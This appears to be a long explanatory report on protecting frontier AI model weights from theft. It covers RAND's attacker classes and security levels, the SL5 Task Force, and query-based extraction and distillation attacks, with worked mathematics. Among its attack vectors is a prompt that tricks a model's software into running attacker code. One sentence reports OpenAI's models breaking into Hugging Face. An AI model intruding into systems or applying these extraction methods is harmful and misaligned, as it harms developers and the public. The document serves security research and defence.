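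Which of these losses is worst depends on the thief. Someone with stolen weights can run the model almost at once but may learn little about how to build the next one. Stolen designs or code are useful only to an organisation that can afford to train its own model, but they may save it money over several generations of models. A government with plenty of chips might prefer the designs, while a criminal group would have little use for anything but the weights. We can therefore learn more from the known cases about how easily outsiders and insiders can reach secrets than about how well developers guard the weights, which may be under much stronger controls.

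### Promises and a reporting duty

Within months of the LLaMA leak, AI companies were publicly promising to protect model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) dates the first set of promises to 21 July 2023, when leading AI companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The commitments were not legally binding, but they influenced other governments. Six of the nine processes in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* were measures that many leading companies had already committed to that July.

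Four days after the White House announcement, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), arguing that advanced models needed protection far beyond the normal standard for commercial technology. Its main proposal was two-party control over every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and gets access for a limited time.

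In Nevo's example of a company with 50 employees, the probability that at least one is willing to take part in a leak is about 64 per cent. If a leak takes two willing people, the probability that the company employs at least two falls to about 26 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. This calculation overstates the protection in one respect, because a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without checking it.

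Anthropic also wanted developers to follow two existing frameworks for secure software, SSDF and SLSA. Together they create a chain of custody that lets people trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. Like a signature, a chain of custody protects mainly against tampering, so much of this early call for action was as relevant to sabotage as to theft.

Anthropic suggested that the US government could make both recommendations a condition of its contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. A 2021 executive order had set a similar condition for software suppliers, and according to Anthropic, the industry had invested heavily to keep its federal customers. Anthropic also proposed that the government treat AI developers much like critical infrastructure, with more sharing of information about attackers. At the time, Anthropic was still implementing its own recommendations.

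The first legal duty followed on 30 October 2023, in President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the federal government about "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of certain powerful models, as quoted in VentureBeat, and about the physical and digital measures that protected them. The order called these "dual-use foundation models" because they could serve both military and civilian purposes. The duty was only to report, so a company could have met it by accurately describing poor security. The reports would still have given officials information that outside researchers lacked about what several developers were doing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

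RAND published an interim report at about the same time as the order, and the final report in May 2024. The interim report identified about 40 distinct ways of attacking the weights and cited evidence that attackers already used such methods. Nevo told VentureBeat that he was not worried about existing models, but he thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. He did not think developers were on track to protect them by then.

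Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, said in the same article that he spent almost half his time protecting a single terabyte-sized file, which held the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude. He said he worried more about someone dangerous getting the technology than about Anthropic losing valuable property. If the company's own account of its motives is accurate, Anthropic was giving weight to some of the harm to outsiders that companies ignore, according to the student's market-failure argument.

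Nevo's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

### What OpenAI asked researchers to work on

Among these documents, the earliest detailed request for research from a developer is OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024. OpenAI explained why weights are harder to protect than other valuable files. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep it offline. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities can do the same with their most important keys, or split a key so that several people have to combine their parts. But a model has to be online to serve customers, and researchers need access to the weights to develop the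 next one. Special hardware can protect small keys while they are in use, but it can perform only a limited range of operations.

OpenAI set out six areas of work:

1. Trusted computing for AI chips. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip that runs the model, and only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. Each chip would also prove cryptographically that it was genuine and unaltered. OpenAI described the technology as nascent, noted that earlier versions for ordinary processors had had security flaws, and said that success was "far from given".
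2. Isolation of networks and customers. Sensitive systems should be able to work while cut off from the internet, including the networks that administrators use to manage them. In a shared data centre, neither another customer nor the cloud company's own engineers should be able to reach the weights.
3. Physical and operational security for data centres. Alongside guards, monitoring and a ban on bringing in storage devices, OpenAI wanted research on checking the supply chain, on equipment that reveals tampering, and on remote "kill switches" that isolate a site or wipe its data if an intruder gets in.
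4. Audits and standards designed for AI, so that a developer can check whether the company hosting its model protects it properly.
5. AI for cyber defence. OpenAI was already using its models to analyse security records that were too numerous for human analysts.
6. Resilience, redundancy and research. Researchers should look for ways around all of these measures, and developers should combine the measures so that the whole system survives when one of them fails.

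The list includes both research problems and matters of money and management. The chip proposals raise hard technical questions, while better audits mostly require someone to write and enforce standards. OpenAI did not mention limiting how much data can leave a server, which the student had mentioned in parentheses a year earlier, although isolating a network serves some of the same purpose. OpenAI invited outsiders to apply for its cybersecurity grants with projects on these subjects, but the invitation did not include access to its own network.

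### Would a thief gain much?

All of this effort would be poorly spent if anyone could download an equally good model a few months later. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaking weights because the open-source community was catching up quickly and people already knew how to train models. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked how much risk open-weight models add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology, and found little evidence of added risk so far. The same test applies to a stolen model, which is dangerous only to the extent that it lets the thief do things they could not do without it.

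Both leaks fit the objection. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with downloadable weights in July 2023, so people who took the leaked model had a head start of about four months. Mistral had built its leaked model by retraining Llama 2, which was already public.

However, the gap has not closed. Moonshot said in 2026, according to CBS News, that its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The Cipher Brief mentions expert estimates, made after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that China was seven to ten months behind the United States. These estimates compare countries, so they give only a rough idea of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

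The length of the thief's advantage also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose that a developer uses a finished model internally for r months before releasing it, and that an equally capable open model appears L months after the release. A thief who takes the weights s months after the model is finished, and needs u months to get it working, has it to himself for

r + L − s − u months.

If r = 3, L = 7 and u = 1, a thief who steals the model as soon as it is finished gets nine months, while one who steals it five months after release (s = 8) gets one month. The numbers are only illustrative, but with the same lag, an early theft can be valuable and a late one nearly pointless.

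The argument for concentrating on unreleased models, which The Cipher Brief calls the real risk to American interests, is that a rival could use a stolen one to develop better models of its own. Developers may never release some of these models, including ones they build to speed up their own AI research or to produce training data. A thief might keep part of the benefit even after an open model had caught up with the stolen one. The thief could also distil the stolen model into smaller models that need fewer chips, which would help a Chinese developer get around US export controls.

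Nevo's answer to Rodriguez and Harris addressed a slightly different worry, that a stolen model would soon be out of date. He accepted that this mattered in a race between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. He thought it mattered much less if the attacker wanted to do something terrible, because a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one harmless. This is a good answer to the worry about ageing, but it is weaker against the open-weights objection, because if a model with the same dangerous ability later becomes free to download, preventing the theft only delays the danger.

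A delay can still be very valuable. If the new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for example, a few months may let defenders find and repair many of those flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A delay is less valuable against a danger that nobody can do much to prepare for. The choice between the two positions therefore depends on what defenders would do with the time, and on the lag in the particular ability that makes a model dangerous, which an average over many tests could hide. It also depends on whether open-weight developers will keep publishing their best models once those models have such abilities. If they stop, the lag has no upper limit, and theft may be the only way for an outsider to get such a model.

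How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on security. If OpenAI's accusations against Moonshot are right, some open-weight developers have been catching up partly by training on the outputs of closed models. Better protection against this would slow them down and make a stolen copy of the newest model worth more.

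## How could an attacker reach the weights, and what would stop each kind of attacker?

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop, because measures that keep a hobbyist away from a model's weights will not keep out an intelligence agency, and those that might are too expensive and disruptive to use on every model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) is the most detailed early attempt to tie that decision to specific measures. It sorts attackers into five classes, estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack, and describes five matching levels of protection.

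By then, some developers had promised stronger security for more dangerous models but had not published concrete plans. Without a common scale, officials could not tell from these promises whether a company expected to stop a criminal gang or a foreign government.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (the conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for the government's national security agencies, and six came from the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage, mainly to find out which attacks had worked in the real world.

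In consultation with the experts, they defined five classes of "operational capacity":

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
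| OC4 | 100, including human spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

Each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same government can appear in two rows. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. The protection a model needs against a powerful state therefore depends on how much that state wants it.

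RAND's OC3 category includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and hacking skill but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although only some of the necessary measures overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways in

An attack vector is a route that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if its researchers found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that are not public. Readers have to take that last group on trust. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

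- Running unauthorised code. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.
- Compromising existing credentials. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems by deceiving an employee with a targeted message, a technique known as spearphishing.
- Undermining the access control system. An operation that came to light in 2012 had exploited a weak cryptographic function to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.
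- Bypassing the main security system. A developer may guard one copy of the weights well and leave another on a less secure server.
- AI-specific attacks. A prompt may trick the software around a model into running the attacker's code. Extraction and distillation also belong here.
- Unusual access to data or networks. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, from which a spy nearby may be able to recover data.
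- Physical access. A visitor could leave a tampered device behind. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.
- Supply chain attacks. The attacker tampers with equipment that the developer buys or with outside code that it builds into its own.
- Human intelligence. The attacker bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets an agent hired.

The categories overlap. RAND uses the breach of the American retailer Target as an example of stolen credentials, but it also looks like a supply chain attack, because the hackers got in through the company that serviced Target's heating and air conditioning. Most real thefts would need several of these vectors in turn.

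### From scores to security levels

RAND asked the experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed against a single target, for each vector and each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only commercially available security, plus any particular defence that the attack aimed at, such as tamper-resistant hardware. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to bear the cost and risk.

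The scores help determine where each defence belongs. If s(v, k) is the score of vector v for class OCk, then defences against v enter at

SLk, for the smallest k such that s(v, k) > 1.

Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, so defences against it start at SL3. Placing an agent among the job candidates scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so a developer doesn't need to defend against it until SL4. Military takeover scores 2 for OC5 and lower for every other class.

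Ten vectors score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest jump is between OC2 and OC3, where bribery, extortion and several kinds of physical intrusion first score above 1. Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 through OC3 but higher for at least one of the state classes. (RAND gives the number as eight in its text, but its table has nine.) They include placed agents, signals leaking from equipment and armed break-ins, which an ordinary company's security team has little reason to consider.

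### What each level requires

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs, and a developer can meet most of its requirements by buying modern products. The weights are stored in a cloud provider's data centre, staff keep their software up to date, a log records who opened sensitive files, and users log in with a password and a second proof of identity (multifactor authentication). RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to add flaws than remove them.

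SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It consists mainly of good standard practice, applied everywhere, because an attacker can use one forgotten server to get around the other defences. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices, logs every sensitive interaction, has outsiders test its defences, and requires physical security keys for sensitive logins. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached it.

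At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. Staff can work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also reduces the number of people with access, runs an insider threat programme and sets decoys to reveal intruders. It checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

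SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies. These agencies may hold a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so can't have fixed. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with two, because 50 may be enough to break through several defences and the software that monitors them. At SL4, the developer therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The developer also gives employees occasional integrity tests and vets investors.

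SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. This is a weaker claim than for SL1 to SL4, which "can likely" stop the attackers they are designed for. Under SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody gets unsupervised access, and hardware and software come only from the developer itself or from extremely reliable suppliers.

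RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were independent and an attacker had an even chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 per cent at SL3, about 6 per cent at SL4 and about 0.4 per cent at SL5. In practice, layers often share a supplier or an administrator, so one weakness may let an attacker through several at once.

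### What companies cannot buy or do alone

In 2024 a company could not buy everything it needed for SL4. Confidential computing for AI was not ready for production, and its progress depended largely on chip makers. RAND (2024) judged that SL5, protection from the most capable attackers, was not yet possible for a model connected to the internet, and that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years.

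Closing some of these gaps would take money and engineering, while others need powers that companies don't have. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government programme to address both. It would include data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Companies would also need better ways to screen staff, possibly through changes to employment law, for which nuclear power rules offer a precedent. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would test the systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days and physical intrusion, in ways that commercial testers cannot match. Intelligence agencies would also warn developers about planned thefts.

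The last two items are the hardest to replace. A company can hire former intelligence officers, and RAND wants this kind of experience on the security team at SL4, but former officers cannot bring current secret intelligence with them. Without government help, a developer would therefore have to guess what its most dangerous attackers can do.

### One stolen password

An attacker could send a convincing message to an employee who works with the weights and trick them into typing their password into a fake login page. This does not require the resources of a state. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with spearphishing and similar methods.

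At SL1 the attacker needs a second proof of identity as well as the password. But RAND cites a criminal service that could get around multifactor authentication for $400 a month, well within an OC1 budget. The attacker has a fair chance of getting in, and the access log may only help the developer work out afterwards what happened.

The security key at SL2 stops this version of the attack. The employee plugs the key into a computer or holds it nearby. The key responds only to the genuine site, so the fake page receives nothing the attacker can use on the genuine site.

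A more determined attacker might infect the employee's computer and wait for a genuine login, or bribe the employee. The key doesn't stop either attack, because the employee really has logged in. SL3 is the first level that defends well against these attacks. The account gives access to an interface for working with the model, not to the weight file, and a request for anything more sensitive goes to another person. Automatic monitoring may also detect unusual activity by the employee.

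A state might have a zero-day that breaks the interface. At SL4 the attacker would still have to get a very large file past a hardware limit on outgoing data and defeat the confidential computing to read the weights. At SL5 a stolen account is useless from outside, because the copies of the weights used for training and research have no outside connection. The attacker would have to get someone into the building, where that person would be supervised.

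However, this does not protect the copy that answers customers' requests, which has to stay online. RAND recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers, as existing devices do for cryptographic keys. Until such a device exists, an attacker who can't reach the research copy will try the commercial one.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are based on expert opinion, not measurement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions and disregarded claims that known cases contradicted. The cases are good evidence that an attack can work, but they are little help in estimating how often it fails, since companies and attackers have little reason to publish failures.

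The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. Their opinions varied much more on spies, physical intrusion, supply chains, and OC4 and OC5 attackers in general. They largely agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2 but argued about details of SL3. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so an average of their views would mean little. RAND also reports a heated debate about limits on outgoing data, which some experts considered extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

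Another problem with using the scores to support the levels is that the experts scored attacks against a company with roughly SL1 protection. The scores indicate which attacks such a company should fear, but not how much better it would do with the recommended defences. The claim that SL3 would probably stop a criminal syndicate therefore depends on the experts' general judgement. Even SL1 looks doubtful, since the experts gave amateurs a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress through social engineering against a company at that level. RAND concedes that SL1 is reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

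The scoring rule also doesn't fully determine the levels. Planted devices score 2 even for OC1, yet routine sweeps for them begin at SL3. RAND says it adjusted the levels through repeated consultation and did not follow a strict formula. This is sensible, but another group of experts could have drawn up different levels from the same scores.

The 20 per cent threshold is also rather high. If ten attackers each had a 15 per cent chance of success and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be

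1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80.

Assuming that attackers succeed or fail independently makes this estimate too pessimistic, because ten attackers who all need the same flaw will all fail if the target doesn't have it. Still, a score of 1 is not a reason to ignore an attack that many people are likely to try.

The experts agreed that their estimates for the AI-specific attacks were highly uncertain. RAND marked all five of these vectors, along with social engineering and password guessing, as likely to change very rapidly. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that the warning should have covered other kinds of hacking too. The definitions of the classes can still apply, because they compare an operation with what a given number of skilled people could do, but some of the examples may be out of date, since a hobbyist with a capable AI agent may no longer belong in OC1.

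RAND gives two reasons its scores may be too low for states. Most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public, and a state that has already paid for a tool can reuse it cheaply, so its development cost is a poor predictor of whether the state will use it. The scores are a reasonable guide to priorities up to SL3. Above that level, they mainly reflect that informed people expect serious trouble and disagree about how to prevent it.

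### A standard for the middle level

RAND described its 2024 levels as a starting point, not as a standard for certifying companies. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) goes further for that level, proposing 262 security controls, or individual safeguards, to protect weights from organised crime and insiders. It adapts them from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that many organisations with high security needs already use. Security teams therefore don't have to learn a new system, and auditors can check the controls one by one.

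The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, close to the 29 that scored above 1 for OC3 in 2024. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. That is in line with its advice in 2024, when it urged frontier developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and start insider threat programmes. It thought most of its urgent measures would take about a year, and developers had not yet fully implemented them.

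SL3 is a sensible place to begin. It is the lowest level that deals with insiders, whom the experts agreed were a serious danger, and it doesn't require unbuilt technology or help from intelligence agencies. But a company that implements all 262 controls has prepared only for OC3, which falls short of a state's ordinary operations. RAND also cannot make anyone adopt the controls. In 2025, it reported that its researchers had looked for lessons on adoption in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, where compliance regimes enforce security standards.

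### Ideas are harder to guard than files

Stronger protection for the weights may lead a thief to target the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to these "insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

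Algorithmic insights can be very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer that stole two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The rate is an average for the whole field, and much of the progress came from published research, so it doesn't measure the value of any one company's secrets.

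A developer can encrypt a weight file, count the copies and limit how much data leaves the server. Limiting outgoing data is almost useless for protecting an insight, because somebody can pass it on in a short conversation or read it off a screen. An insight may also be in source code, a chat message, a slide and the heads of 30 researchers at once. The participants whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence operations and careless staff as highly feasible routes to insights for every class of attacker, including amateurs, but the 2024 experts gave amateurs little chance of obtaining weights through bribery.

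The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, documents and systems so that few employees know the whole of an important technique. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good standard practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separate network zones. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-standard vetting, and accept restrictions on where they travel and whom they talk to.

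Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere with daily work more than weight security does, because few researchers need to copy a weight file but almost all need to talk about their results. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. But it can't neglect the weights, because someone who has them may be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

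### Preparing for SL5

The most developed public work on the top security level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years.

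The group produced a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It lists senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, though this does not imply endorsement.

Their design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites, but traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which contain the machines that read the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.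 The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

RAND could not say how to give customers access to an SL5 model. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by designing for a developer that gets most of the value of its models from automating AI research inside the company. A model used this way may never need an outside connection. The design therefore suits the unreleased models whose theft would give a rival the longest advantage, but not models that the developer also sells to the public.

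Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough without the government, or whether any long-distance link can withstand the best-resourced states. Current AI chips also lack security features that the design needs, and developers have to approach chip makers early because these features take years to develop. No one can yet reliably screen incoming training data for poisoned examples, which can get in even when the network is cut off. According to a researcher's profile at MATS, an AI safety training programme, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

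### Would this slow research down?

Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, the experts whom RAND interviewed argued most about those that would reduce productivity, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The SL5 design would slow researchers down, because anyone who wants to change a program inside an enclave has to wait for tests and a signature. It might also make it infeasible to train a single model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange far more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the data between sites once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

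RAND argues that the narrow interface from SL3 eases much of this conflict, because a company can let people work with the weights without giving them the file. The SL5 design applies a similar idea by keeping many experiments outside the enclaves. This works less well for people who study a model's internal workings, because their research consists of reading the weights.

Nevo replies differently, proposing to build the tools now and decide later whether to use them. He calls this "optionality" and argues that having the option does not in itself slow anyone down. The SL5 Task Force shares this aim and wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

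This reduces the cost only until the developer uses the option, and the developer still has to choose at some point, probably when competition is fiercest. Nevo points out that competition discourages spending on security, so the developer has a strong reason to delay. A theft is also most valuable soon after a model is finished, and a developer that begins the switch only when tests reveal a dangerous ability would leave the model under weaker protection for six months during that period. Nevo's plan includes small prototype facilities that could take in such a model in an emergency. These could run the model but not train its successor, so a developer that wants to keep training under SL5 has to decide before it knows what the model can do.

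## Can a model be stolen by querying it?

Most of the measures in RAND's levels protect a file. But a commercial model also has to answer its customers, and each answer reveals a little about the weights because it depends on them. A customer who tries to steal a model this way may have one of three aims. The most ambitious is to recover the exact weights, the numbers in the developer's file. The second is to make a copy with different weights that gives the same answers as the original, which may be just as useful. Many copiers want only similar ability, meaning a model that does about as well as the original at some kind of work but answers many individual questions differently.

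Researchers have used queries to recover the exact parameters of small models and, with one unavoidable ambiguity, a single layer of some large ones. The campaigns that American developers reported in 2026 tried to reproduce a model's abilities, which are easier to copy than its parameters and harder to protect.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

In the mid-2010s, several cloud companies let customers train small models on their own data and query them. Some also let a model's owner charge other people for each query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a user could often work out the model by querying it, sometimes for less than ten cents.

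Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results (written w·x) and adds a constant b. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

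Suppose that d = 2 and the hidden values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | p returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first row gives b, and subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A third query such as (2, 0) would have wasted the attacker's money, because its equation follows from the first two and doesn't involve w₂. Rounding is only a weak defence, because if the service returned p to two decimal places, the attacker would still get about 1.95 for w₁, −0.98 for w₂ and 0.49 for b.

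Tramèr and colleagues trained models to stand in for a victim's. Copying the logistic regression models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to train can be stolen with very few queries.

A neural network's equations are nonlinear, but a computer can still search for weights that fit them. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Copying a face recognition model with 412,160 unknowns took only 41,216 queries. That is too few to determine the weights, because many different sets would fit the same answers, but the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about a thousandth. An attacker can therefore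 copy a model's answers closely without recovering its exact weights.

The obvious countermeasure is to return a label, such as "yes", without its probability. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched the original more than 99 per cent of the time, although some of these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

None of these extraction methods scales to a whole language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The best earlier methods rely on tiny changes to the input, but text can only change by whole tokens. Language models also contain components that those methods cannot handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any model previously extracted.

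### One layer of a large model

Carlini, who also kept the list of papers on adversarial examples, and his colleagues went after the last layer of the model instead. To choose the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies this by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W × g.

The model then converts the scores z into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest version of LLaMA, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

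A model with only three tokens and two hidden numbers, u and v, might give the tokens scores of u, v and u + v. Anyone who collects a few lists of these scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and conclude that the scores depend on only two numbers. The number of independent directions in which such lists vary is called their rank. If a model has h hidden numbers and an attacker collects all the scores for more than h random prompts, the collection has rank h.

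Rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much the scores varied in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047 directions.

The same calculation yields W, except that the attacker gets W × G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. More queries would not help, because the original model and one with a changed W and a matching change to its hidden vectors give identical scores:

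(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × g) = W × g.

In the small example, doubling the weights in W and halving u and v would leave the outputs unchanged, so the attacker can recover the layer only up to a linear change of coordinates.

In practice, no commercial service showed its customers all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. This was enough. By adding a large bias B to four tokens, the attacker could force them into the top five beside a reference token. If y is the log-probability returned for one of them and y′ the reference token's, the gap between the two original scores is

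y − y′ − B.

Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the scores relative to the reference token, which was all the attack required.

For two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix for about $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not previously confirmed. For babbage-002 and two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the dimension, for between $2 and $800, and did not extract the matrices for security reasons. They estimated that the GPT-3.5 matrices would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiments, confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

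This attack steals only one layer, which is not enough to run the model. In the smallest LLaMA, W has about 131 million entries, just under 2 per cent of the model's seven billion parameters, and in the largest it makes up about 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not linear, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen matrix. An intruder could hide other weights in the server's answers, but only after breaking into the server. Other researchers have also stolen only parts of models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions thefts of the rule by which a model picks its next token and of the prompts that a company uses to adapt a model.

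OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the bias would stop the attack, but some customers use it legitimately, for example to keep answers within a fixed format.

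### Learning from the answers

Distillation avoids the mathematics of recovering weights. The distiller sends prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, stores its answers and trains another model, the student, to produce them. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + …],

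where q is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The total falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answer more likely. This is how developers train language models on any text, so the student can have a completely different architecture from the teacher.

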